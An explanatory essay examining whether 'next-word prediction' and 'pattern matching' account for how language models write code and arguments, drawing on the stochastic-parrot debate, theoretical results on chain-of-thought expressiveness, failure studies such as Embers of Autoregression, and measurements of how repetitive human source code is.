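# Can Pattern Recognition and Next-Word Prediction Explain How AI Writes Code and Arguments?

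## What the claim says and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each piece that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work like this. People use them to write software, essays, reports and political arguments, and the results are often good enough to use. Many observers argue that this success doesn't require intelligence. They say that most code repeats patterns programmers have typed thousands of times and most arguments repeat familiar moves, so a machine trained on enough examples can produce either by prediction.

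### The claim in its holders' words

In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) put forward an early version of the claim and applied it to people as much as to machines. He suggested that knowing how to write amounts to knowing how words correlate, such as which word tends to come first, which best follows one given word, and which best follows two. A writer weighs all these correlations together. The same analysis works at larger scales, such as what kind of second chapter suits a given kind of first chapter, and for other products, including Hanson's examples of computer programs and mathematical theorems. Anyone with a large collection of text can find low-order correlations, which involve only a few words, by counting. In many fields, though, high-order correlations come from what he called "deep" knowledge structures, which do not reduce well to low-order ones.

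Hanson's evidence was eighteen years of grading essays. In his experience, the median student mostly learns which words go together and which combinations sound approving. When the deep structure gives one answer to an exam question and the correlations suggest another, most students answer wrongly. He called talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling", found it in polite conversation, TED talks and punditry, and predicted that machines would slowly get better at it. He did not claim that all writing is babbling, and he offered no evidence about how much code is babbling.

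The best-known name for the claim, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021). They argued that a language pairs forms (letters, words, sentences) with meanings, and that a model trained on text has no access to the meanings because the text contains only the forms. The model also has no intention to communicate, they argued, and its output looks coherent because people habitually build a picture of whoever is addressing them, even when nobody is. They therefore described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The paper discussed BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and much of it concerns bias, cost and accountability, but it also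 relies on experimental evidence that models had passed tests of language understanding by using accidental cues in the questions. Bender repeated the core of the argument, that language models only manipulate form, in the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026).

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, likes using language models to program. In January 2024 he wrote that they can at most interpolate between the programs in their training data, but that most programming requires little more, because it consists of "regurgitating the same things in slightly different forms". GPT-4 had written him a script that grouped his rental bookings by month, and it was correct on the first try. He reasoned that the training data certainly included similar scripts, but almost certainly none with that grouping and that file format. GPT-4 did badly on a bloom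 filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item probably belongs to a set. A good bloom filter needs several unrelated hash functions, which turn a string into a number, and GPT-4 wrote two that were very similar. When Sanfilippo asked separately for a single function with many unrelated outputs, it produced a more acceptable one.

Even then, Sanfilippo did not hold the parrot view, and he wrote in the same post that next-word training must produce some abstract model, however patchy. In December 2025 he wrote that almost everybody had finally dropped the parrot view. In a July 2026 post on antirez, he rated the models very good at locally optimal code and weaker, though improving, with big ideas.

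Many people still made the claim. In April, Kyle Kingsbury (2026) wrote in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* that language models predict likely completions "much like a phone autocomplete". He also reported that engineers he trusts see Claude and Codex, two coding tools, sometimes solve complex programming tasks in a single attempt. In *The Drunken Plagiarists*, the pseudonymous Communications of the ACM columnist Kode Vicious argued that code is in a way easier to guess than prose because its syntax is so strict, but that producing correct syntax falls far short of knowing what a program does. Lisikh made a similar case about arguments in *The AI reasoning myth*, a newspaper opinion piece, writing that "supercharged autocomplete engines" cannot deduce anything because they contain no rules of logic.

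### From tokens to coding agents

"Autocomplete" describes some parts of the process better than others. Before training starts, software splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or, in code, stretches of indentation. A common word such as "return" is usually one token, while a rarer name such as "average_rate" is several.

Next-token prediction means training a model to give a probability to each possible next token, given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

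P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p. For example, if the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.01 after "Four score and", the penalty is about 4.6. If it gives "seven" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this process across an enormous body of text.

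*In defense of stochastic parrots*, a defence of the parrot metaphor, describes a model that records each wrong guess in a "statistical word ledger", an account its author admits is overly simple. A ledger better describes an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few tokens and predicts the next one from counts of what followed them in its data. A neural language model has no such table. It uses the same weights for every prediction, and the training goal alone does not determine what computation those weights come to perform. "Autocomplete" therefore describes the task at this stage accurately enough, since a phone keyboard also ranks possible next words, but it does not explain how the model produces the ranking.

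After this training, a model continues documents. Given a request to write a function, it may well continue with a second request, because exercise sheets list one request after another. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected collection, such as requests paired with good replies. The penalty can stay the same while the documents change. "Autocomplete" still fits, provided one adds that the text to complete is now a conversation involving a competent assistant.

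Reinforcement learning on checked answers moves training further from predicting what a person would type. Suppose the task is to write a sorting function. The model generates sixteen attempts, and a program runs each against a set of tests. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that passed and lowers that of the sequences that failed. This requires no human-written answer, and a token's probability comes to reflect what has worked. If all sixteen attempts fail, though, there is no success to reinforce. Sanfilippo argued in his December 2025 post that, with this stage, the supply of human text no longer limits training. A task like making a program faster can provide a clear score for a very long time. "Autocomplete" still describes the token-by-token output, but not what this training rewards.

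Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later tokens can depend on earlier results. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them. Sanfilippo believes the steps help by bringing relevant material into the text and, after reinforcement learning, by steering the sequence towards a useful reply. Kingsbury calls the steps "fanfic" that models write about themselves, and cites research that found them mostly inaccurate. Both can be right, because the steps may help produce an answer and still be a poor account of how the model arrived at it.

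Sanfilippo also insists that written reasoning did not change the underlying model, which has the same architecture and "the same next token target". That is correct about how the model generates text, but "target" is imprecise for reinforcement learning, which trains the model to increase a score.

A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again. The model outputs a command as text, and surrounding software runs it and adds the result, such as an error message or a failed test, to the text that the model continues. Early in 2026, Sanfilippo described on his blog, antirez, how he had set the agent Claude Code to work on intermittent, timing-dependent failures in the Redis tests. The agent kept running the tests until the failure recurred, inspected the state of the processes and fixed the bugs. The word "autocomplete" describes one component of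 such a system but leaves out the loop around it, in which some of the text records what a real program did. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) grants that agents keep rewriting code until it works, but argues that the parrot metaphor still applies, with many parrots forming a flock. The loop does make credit harder to assign, since an agent that succeeds after repeated attempts does so partly because of the test suite.

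### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that a model "only predicts the next word" can mean quite different things. According to Singal's *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the researcher David Manheim made this complaint about the phrase "stochastic parrot" and wrote a paper to separate the possible arguments. For code and argument, the claim has four versions, which two small examples help to separate.

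Take first a request for a function that gives the average price per night over all bookings that guests did not cancel:

```python
def average_rate(bookings):
    kept = [b for b in bookings if not b["cancelled"]]
    nights = sum(b["nights"] for b in kept)
    return sum(b["price"] for b in kept) / nights if nights else None
```

With one stay of 2 nights for 200 euros and another of 8 nights for 400, it returns 600 / 10, or 60 euros.

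The argument concerns two invented towns, Harbury and Milton. Harbury lowered its speed limit and road deaths fell. Milton's streets are much like Harbury's, so a lower limit would probably reduce deaths there too. This is an argument from analogy, one of the recurring forms of argument called argument schemes.

The simplest version of the claim is that the model recalls text or code from its training data and reproduces it word for word, or nearly so. The booking function would then come from somebody's repository, perhaps with hotel rooms in place of flats, and the paragraph about speed limits from a newspaper article about other towns. Kode Vicious describes a student who noticed that a coding assistant's suggestions read like somebody else's file, and the assistant eventually pointed to a file "just like this" in another repository. Test scores raise the same suspicion, because a model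 may have memorized the benchmark answers. Evidence against recall would be a search of the training data that found no near match for a correct output, or continued success when the request contained arbitrary details that nobody could have written up before. Sanfilippo's case for the booking script was of the second kind, and it rested on his estimate of what the training data contained because he had no way to search it.

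A different claim is that the model follows surface patterns, which are regularities in wording or layout that often accompany the right answer but do not make it right. A system that associates "average" with taking a mean and "per night" with dividing a price by a number of nights might compute each booking's nightly rate, 100 and 50, and average those to get 75. (GPT-4's script for Sanfilippo averaged in this way, which may have been all he wanted.) In the argument, a sign of relying on surface patterns would be keeping the conclusion after its support is gone. If the prompt added that every fatal crash in Milton happened on a bypass that the new limit leaves out, a system that only produces plausible paragraphs would still recommend the limit.

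This version predicts that models will fail wherever the cue doesn't match the correct answer, as in Hanson's exam question, so steady accuracy on such cases would be evidence against it. Bender has at times gone further. In a lecture that The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives one of a few stock answers to any question. The literal claim is easy to test, because a system that is right by luck cannot pass hundreds of new programming tasks in a row.

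Under recombination, the model does more: it has learned methods or steps and fits them together to meet a new case. For the bookings code, it combines a filter for cancelled bookings, two totals and a guard against dividing by zero. For Milton, it joins the scheme of analogy to the check that goes with it, whether the towns are alike in the respect that matters, and the bypass then changes the conclusion. Sanfilippo's "interpolation" is this kind of explanation. Evidence can count against it by showing that a model handles each part alone but cannot assemble them, as with GPT-4's hash functions in the bloom filter. Recombination would also be too weak an explanation if a model solved a problem with a method that its training data lacked. Whoever applies this second test has to say beforehand what counts as a part, because any new method, even a human one, consists of old steps if it is divided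 finely enough.

Some people who hold the claim would not be persuaded otherwise by any of these results. They would call the function prediction whether it returns 60 or 75, and would say the same of the case for the speed limit with or without the bypass, because the last operation is always a choice among probable tokens. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, set aside whether the models work and ask what kind of working is happening and at whose cost. If every possible output counts as prediction, no output can be evidence against the claim. The position could still be true, but it is a view about what "intelligence" should mean or who answers for a text, so any argument against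 it has to address those questions.

The claim becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict what AI will be able to do. A critic in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* objects to a writer who seems to treat the phrase "statistically informed guesses" as a rebuttal of claims that AI will transform the world. If a speaker adds that the models will therefore fail at some task, the claim becomes testable, and the models' performance on that task can count against it.

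"Pattern matching" can be used just as broadly. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave language models sentences with most content words replaced by nonsense. From "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model recovered "He dragged a spare chair". The researchers attribute this to pattern matching, but recovering meaning from sentence structure is very different from matching familiar phrases.

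### A working meaning of intelligence

People disagree about what "artificial intelligence" means. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. The Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation, does little to settle whether language models are intelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes some people who think language models have passed the test and show signs of intelligence, some who think they have passed but show none, and some who deny that they have passed.

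A usable meaning should at least let all these people agree on what happened in a given trial. For code and argument, it can consist of three abilities. The first is solving cases unlike those the system learned from, which Hanson's exam question tests. The second is following new rules. For example, a programmer told that a late cancellation now counts as half a stay changes both totals in the booking function, and a debater told that the judges will disregard analogies finds other support for the speed limit. The third is finding one's own errors, for instance by working through the two bookings by hand, getting 60, and seeing that the code returns 75.

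This meaning leaves out consciousness, the intention to communicate and responsibility for what a text asserts. Bender and colleagues care particularly about the last two, and a system could have all three abilities without answering that part of their objection. A system can also have each ability to a different degree, or have some without the others. Kingsbury describes a colleague who showed Claude a photograph of snow on a barn roof. Claude explained in detail the differential equations for sagging beams, although the roof was supporting all of the snow.

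## What a system trained to predict text can compute

The formula that multiplies token probabilities into the probability of a whole text is known as the chain rule. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the training penalties of −ln p for the separate tokens add up to

L = −ln P(t₁) − ln P(t₂ | t₁) − … − ln P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) = −ln P(t₁ … tₙ)

This total is the loss, and lowering it means raising the probability the model gives the text. Over a large collection, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context. If an opening is followed by "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of 0.5, which brings a penalty of about 0.69 either way.

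The chain rule holds for every possible collection of texts, including one that consists entirely of hard questions with correct answers. So for any pattern of text, there is a next-token predictor that could reproduce it, and writing one token at a time is not in itself a limit. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. But the rule does not show how large such a predictor would have to be, or whether training would find it.

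The loss also depends only on p, not on how the model arrives at it. Suppose a training document contains "17 × 24 = 408". A model that has stored this line and a model that multiplies will have the same loss on the answer if they give 408 the same probability. The difference shows up in the loss only over many products. A procedure for multiplying lowers the loss on all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, whereas stored answers don't help with pairs that were missing from the training data. A system can also combine stored answers with a procedure. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses children's multiplication tables as an example of a lookup table. A child who knows 7 × 4 by heart still has to carry and add to get 17 × 24.

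### Why a table cannot do the work

The simplest predictor would be a table that lists every context with the tokens that followed it. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five tokens. A collection of 30 trillion tokens contains at most 30 trillion of these sequences, or one in ten billion. Most of the rest are gibberish, but longer contexts are a problem even when they make sense. For a context of a thousand tokens, which is a few pages of text, the number of possible sequences has about 4,700 digits, and a new request of that length will almost never match an earlier text in full.

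An n-gram model gets around this by using only the last few tokens, so it loses any information that came earlier. The last line of the booking function in the previous section adds up the prices "for b in kept", where "kept" holds the bookings that guests did not cancel. A predictor that uses only the five tokens before "kept" cannot distinguish that correct name from "bookings", which would include the cancelled stays.

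In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a complete table. A large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one person's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge types, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every remark in advance. He compared it to someone who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves against the other.

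Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allowed that a machine could be intelligent even if its mechanisms for learning and solving problems were unlike a human's.

An obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. Block calculated that with 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and a hundred sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimated that a table as large as the universe would cover less than a minute of talk. Block replied to the objection that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. This defends his thesis well, but it gives no reason to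 think that any real system works like his machine.

Several writers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the size of the table. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports their argument that a compact, efficient program capable of open conversation would differ greatly from such a table, because nobody could explain its compactness without supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found this extremely interesting but took no position on whether such a program would have a mind. Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, made a similar case using a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A book listing every possible sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so a book that could exist and do the task would have to contain something like instructions for addition. He argued that even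 this behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities.

Block anticipated a version of this. He wrote that anyone who adds "without an impossibly large search" to the definition of intelligence has already accepted that a system's internal workings matter. He also suggested that a modest table combined with a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in an ordinary test, since people misread sentences and lose interest. The second point is the relevant one for language models. They are too small to hold a complete table, but they could hold a mixture of stored passages and surface patterns, or a set of general methods.

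### What written steps add

Writing intermediate steps can let even a very simple predictor compute something it otherwise couldn't. A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs. No single sum of this kind can compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. But the predictor can compute it in two steps, each a weighted sum with a cut-off. Given bits a and b, it first writes an extra token c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes its answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

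*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves more generally that, for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate that function. The proof breaks the calculation into small operations like the two above and gives each its own token. Each token is then easy to learn, because the data show the intermediate results as well as the final answer.

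Malach also tested the idea on multiplication, using a small network without attention, the mechanism that lets most language models draw selectively on earlier tokens. The network was trained on long multiplication written out step by step for three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. On 1,000 pairs from the remaining quarter, it gave exactly the right product 96.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 1.2% on the same pairs, and GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier test. The network can't have achieved its score by recalling whole answers, since its training data did not contain those products. However, encoding a pair such as "3×5" as a single token made the task easier, because the network could memorise the single-digit products and learn the procedure for combining them.

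Malach's theorem directly refutes the idea that next-token training can only produce recall, but it is much weaker evidence about training on ordinary text. The theorem requires data that set out the internal steps of the calculation, and the proof takes those steps from a predictor that already performs the calculation. A finished program in a public repository usually leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for each change. Malach acknowledges that suitable data may be expensive or even impossible to obtain.

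*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what written reasoning adds to a transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it has to output something. This limit matters for tasks like following a ball under one of five cups through a series of swaps, where each position depends on the one before. If the series is long enough, a fixed number of layers can't track the ball. But if the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

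The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads its input. Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; still not whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
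| About n | Any finite-state machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself at most a fixed power of n |

The limits in the first two rows depend on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The abilities in the last two come from a construction in which the transformer carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal somewhat idealised the transformer by assuming that its attention selects tokens exactly and that its numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. They also note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

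The match with P still stands in later work such as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). That paper also cites a result by Li and colleagues that written reasoning lets transformers with finite precision solve problems whose steps must be done in order. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the analysis to lower numerical precision and to softmax attention, the graded kind that practical models use. So predicting only the next token does not meaningfully limit what a model could compute, provided it can write as much as it needs before answering.

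### Why "can represent" does not mean "will learn"

A theorem about what a transformer can represent shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Malach discusses the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. A small circuit can compute the answer, but variants of the usual training method that see only strings and final answers need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn the task in some settings, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. If the data also includes a few intermediate results, a linear predictor can learn it efficiently. More recently, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addressed reasoning that transformers can provably learn and extend to longer problems.

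Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task on which next-token training itself prevents a model from becoming an accurate predictor. This would be a worse problem than the more familiar one, that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. But they point out that this calculation assumes a predictor that is right 99% of the time at every step, and that an outer program could correct the errors of such a predictor by checking its work and backtracking. A coding agent that runs tests is one such program.

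Their task is to find a path through a graph with several arms leading out from one centre. In a small example, the centre is 7 and there are two arms:

```text
7 → 12 → 31 → 5
7 → 40 → 9 → 22
```

The model gets the individual links in random order, plus the start, 7, and the goal, 22. It must output 7, 40, 9, 22. Looking forward from 7, the model can't choose between 12 and 40 without following both arms. Working backwards from 22 is easy, because only 9 leads to 22 and only 40 leads to 9.

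During training, though, the model is always given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict 9, it is given 7 and 40 and only needs to find the link that starts with 40. To predict 22, it needs the link that starts with 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up involuntary cues from his coach. The model quickly learns to predict every token except 40 this way, and 40 is very hard to learn by itself. The model would need to discover the whole backward search from that one token, with no feedback for getting part of the search right. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

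Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 such graphs. One of the transformers, GPT-2 large, had already learned from ordinary text. All three models reached perfect accuracy on the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

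The same networks, even those with no earlier training, solved the task when they were trained to write the path backwards from the goal. Another remedy hid the correct answer from the model during training and made it predict all the answer's tokens at once. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this remedy did not work consistently.

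Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that their result does not contradict Malach's. Malach's data give the intermediate steps before the answer, while in the path task the first token depends on steps (the path in reverse) that do not appear before it. A model that first wrote out the reversed path as reasoning would be in the same position as the models that succeeded. The result is therefore a serious problem for learning from finished text and a much smaller one for learning from worked solutions. Finished text often puts things in the wrong order for a learner. An essay states its thesis before the evidence that led the writer to it, and a program's first lines import libraries that only later lines use. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem, since an author may plan the backstory before the conflict that opens the book, but they did not test this.

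In next-token training, a model always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists this mismatch as a pitfall. In later reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model continues from its own output, so it can't rely on an answer that someone else has partly written, though it still needs some successes to learn from.

### The traces that prediction leaves

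If prediction shapes a model, it should be possible to say in advance where the model will do badly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the question. In a task with only one correct answer, it should make no difference, because the first factor is zero for every other answer. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never perfect, so several answers keep some probability, and the model will favor the one that reads most like ordinary text.

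One test used rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and only 13% when they were improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

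McCoy and colleagues also predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of equal complexity. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also decoded a message in a cipher that shifted letters by twelve places as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

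That last answer is fluent, about the right length and wrong, which is what surface patterns should produce. But stored answers can hardly explain the 13%, because the researchers made those messages by replacing words in real sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffling them. GPT-4 may have stored the coded forms of common words, or applied the shift letter by letter and made mistakes. Either would be a kind of recombination, and the model need not have used the same method throughout.

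*Embers of Autoregression* argues that some cases are harder for these models than others, and McCoy and colleagues say they are not calling any of them impossible. In most of the tests they asked only for the answer, although they knew that prompting the models to write out their reasoning could raise the scores considerably.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) returned to the question when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports large improvements, above all on the rare versions of tasks. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% versus 100%), but it wrote far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. A gap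 between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i".

All these percentages come from models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how accurate models are today. McCoy and colleagues suggested that one possible solution was to give models a component that runs Python code, and coding agents now have one. An agent can write a few lines that shift each letter back twelve places, and the program will decode an improbable message as reliably as a probable one. The model still has to choose and write the right program, so any remaining preference for the familiar would appear in the code, for instance as a shift of thirteen when the user asked for twelve.

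### Whether prediction describes the system or its history

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse what shaped it with how it works. He compares training with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. He adds that, according to the neuroscience theory of predictive coding, brains learn by predicting their next sensory input. In that sense people are predictors too, but how a brain or a model learns is separate from the mechanisms that learning builds inside it. As an example, he cites Anthropic's finding that Claude works out where to break a line of text by rotating curves in a six-dimensional space, a method that would be hard to guess from the training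 goal.

The argument succeeds against the inference he is attacking, even without predictive coding. A model gets the same loss whether it recalls a stored answer or calculates it, so we can't tell which it does just from knowing that it was trained on prediction. Malach's network, for example, learned to multiply through next-token prediction.

A language model still predicts text after training, since it chooses each token of its output from among probable ones. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's results, a system that writes out its work this way can still carry out any efficient computation.

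McCoy and colleagues give a better reply, which also draws on evolution. Human ancestors walked on four legs, and biologists trace some back pain to a spine that first evolved for that posture. People like fatty food because it was once scarce, and natural selection explains this appetite even if people aren't thinking about reproduction when they eat. Similarly, because GPT-4 was trained to predict the next word, McCoy and colleagues expected it to have trouble decoding a cipher with a shift of twelve. Anyone who thought of it as simply having learned to decode ciphers would have expected twelve to be as easy as thirteen. The training goal is therefore evidence about the mechanism, even though it doesn't describe it.

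Alexander expects human and machine algorithms to differ, in some important ways, because they had to learn to predict different things. But his argument doesn't support his further claim that the structures between the training goal and the low-level circuits look like "good, normal thinking" in both people and AIs. That may be true for many tasks, but separating the levels can't establish it, because the same separation applies to Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finders. Those models were also trained to predict, and they learned to follow whichever arm they happened to start on.

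## How repetitive human code and arguments are, and what their writers rely on

The idea that prediction is enough to write code and arguments depends partly on the claim that people's own code and arguments are repetitive. If programmers mostly type what other programmers have typed, and debaters mostly repeat stock points, a system that had learned only the repetitions could do much of their work. Sanfilippo said that most programming reproduces the same things in slightly different forms, and Hanson made a similar claim about student essays, but both were going by experience. Software researchers began to measure the repetition in code around 2010, long before language models could write useful functions, and researchers at IBM later did something similar for debates.

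### How much code repeats

Suppose a programmer has to start a new project on a broken keyboard that can only copy and paste, but has access to all the code anyone has ever written. How much of the project could the programmer finish? Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, turned this thought experiment into a measurement. As a stand-in for all existing code, they collected 420 million lines of open-source C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 projects. They cut projects into overlapping sequences of a fixed length and looked for each sequence in the rest of the collection. A token counted as redundant if it belonged to at least one sequence that also appeared elsewhere. (Tokens here are the programming language's own units, such as names, brackets and operators, rather than the pieces of words that a language model uses.)

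Names in code are often arbitrary, so Gabel and Su measured redundancy both in the exact text and after replacing names consistently. With names replaced, `total = total + price` matches `sum = sum + cost`. The table gives the redundant share of the median project.

| Length of sequence | C, exact text | C, names replaced | Java, exact text | Java, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% | 98.3% | 69.5% | 98.2% |
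| 20 tokens | 7.8% | 59.5% | 9.6% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% | 14.8% | 3.9% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

A line of code averages a little under seven tokens. So if names are ignored, almost every line matches another line somewhere, but most code is not part of a five-line passage that appears elsewhere. Gabel and Su were studying accidental similarity, so they excluded import lines, header files and copies of whole files. They thought it entirely possible that every useful statement in C had already been written, but less likely that every useful function had.

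These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, at least for the projects of that time. A system that could only reproduce stored passages would run out of matching code after a few lines. A system that could reuse single lines and change the names could produce nearly all of the code, but it would still need a way to choose and order the lines.

Programmers also spend much of their time changing existing programs. In *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, Barr, Brun and colleagues (2014) examined 15,723 commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) in twelve Java projects. On average, 43% of the lines in a commit already appeared, word for word, somewhere in the version of the program that the programmer was changing. About a tenth of the commits consisted entirely of existing lines, and 16% contained none. Other projects supplied only 9% of the lines on average,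 partly because each project has its own names for things and the study did not replace them. The size and purpose of a change made little difference, and new features reused existing lines about as much as bug fixes did.

The hypothesis in the title comes from research on automatic program repair. Tools such as GenProg fix bugs by copying code from elsewhere in the same program, and their success had suggested that the material for a fix is often already there. Barr and colleagues confirmed this, but they started from finished changes and only had to check whether the pieces existed. A programmer has to choose the pieces and put them in order without seeing the finished change. The largest project in the study had about 371,000 lines to choose from, and even the right ten lines can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways.

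### Predictability in bits

Cross-entropy is a graded measure, whereas a search for copies counts each sequence as either old or new. It is the average training penalty per token on text that the model did not see in training, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that the result is in bits. The penalty is one bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2, and eight bits for a probability of 1/256. A model with a cross-entropy of H bits is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2ᴴ equally likely tokens.

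Hindle and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, used this measure to compare ten Java projects with two large collections of English. They trained n-gram models on 90% of the lines and tested them on the other 10%. For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits with no context to just under 8 bits with the previous nine tokens. For some of the Java projects, it fell below 2 bits. These figures are equivalent to choosing among roughly 250 equally likely options in English and fewer than four in the most predictable Java. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three tokens of context, so much of the regularity is local. For example, almost any programmer can continue `for (i = 0; i < 10` with `; i++`.

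Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's stricter grammar explains why it is more predictable than English. They trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the other nine. The model always predicted unseen lines from its own project better than code from the others, and they concluded that the regularity was not an artefact of Java's syntax. The experiment shows that each project has its own patterns, but it can't show how much of the gap between Java and English comes from syntax, because semicolons and brackets are about equally predictable in every project.

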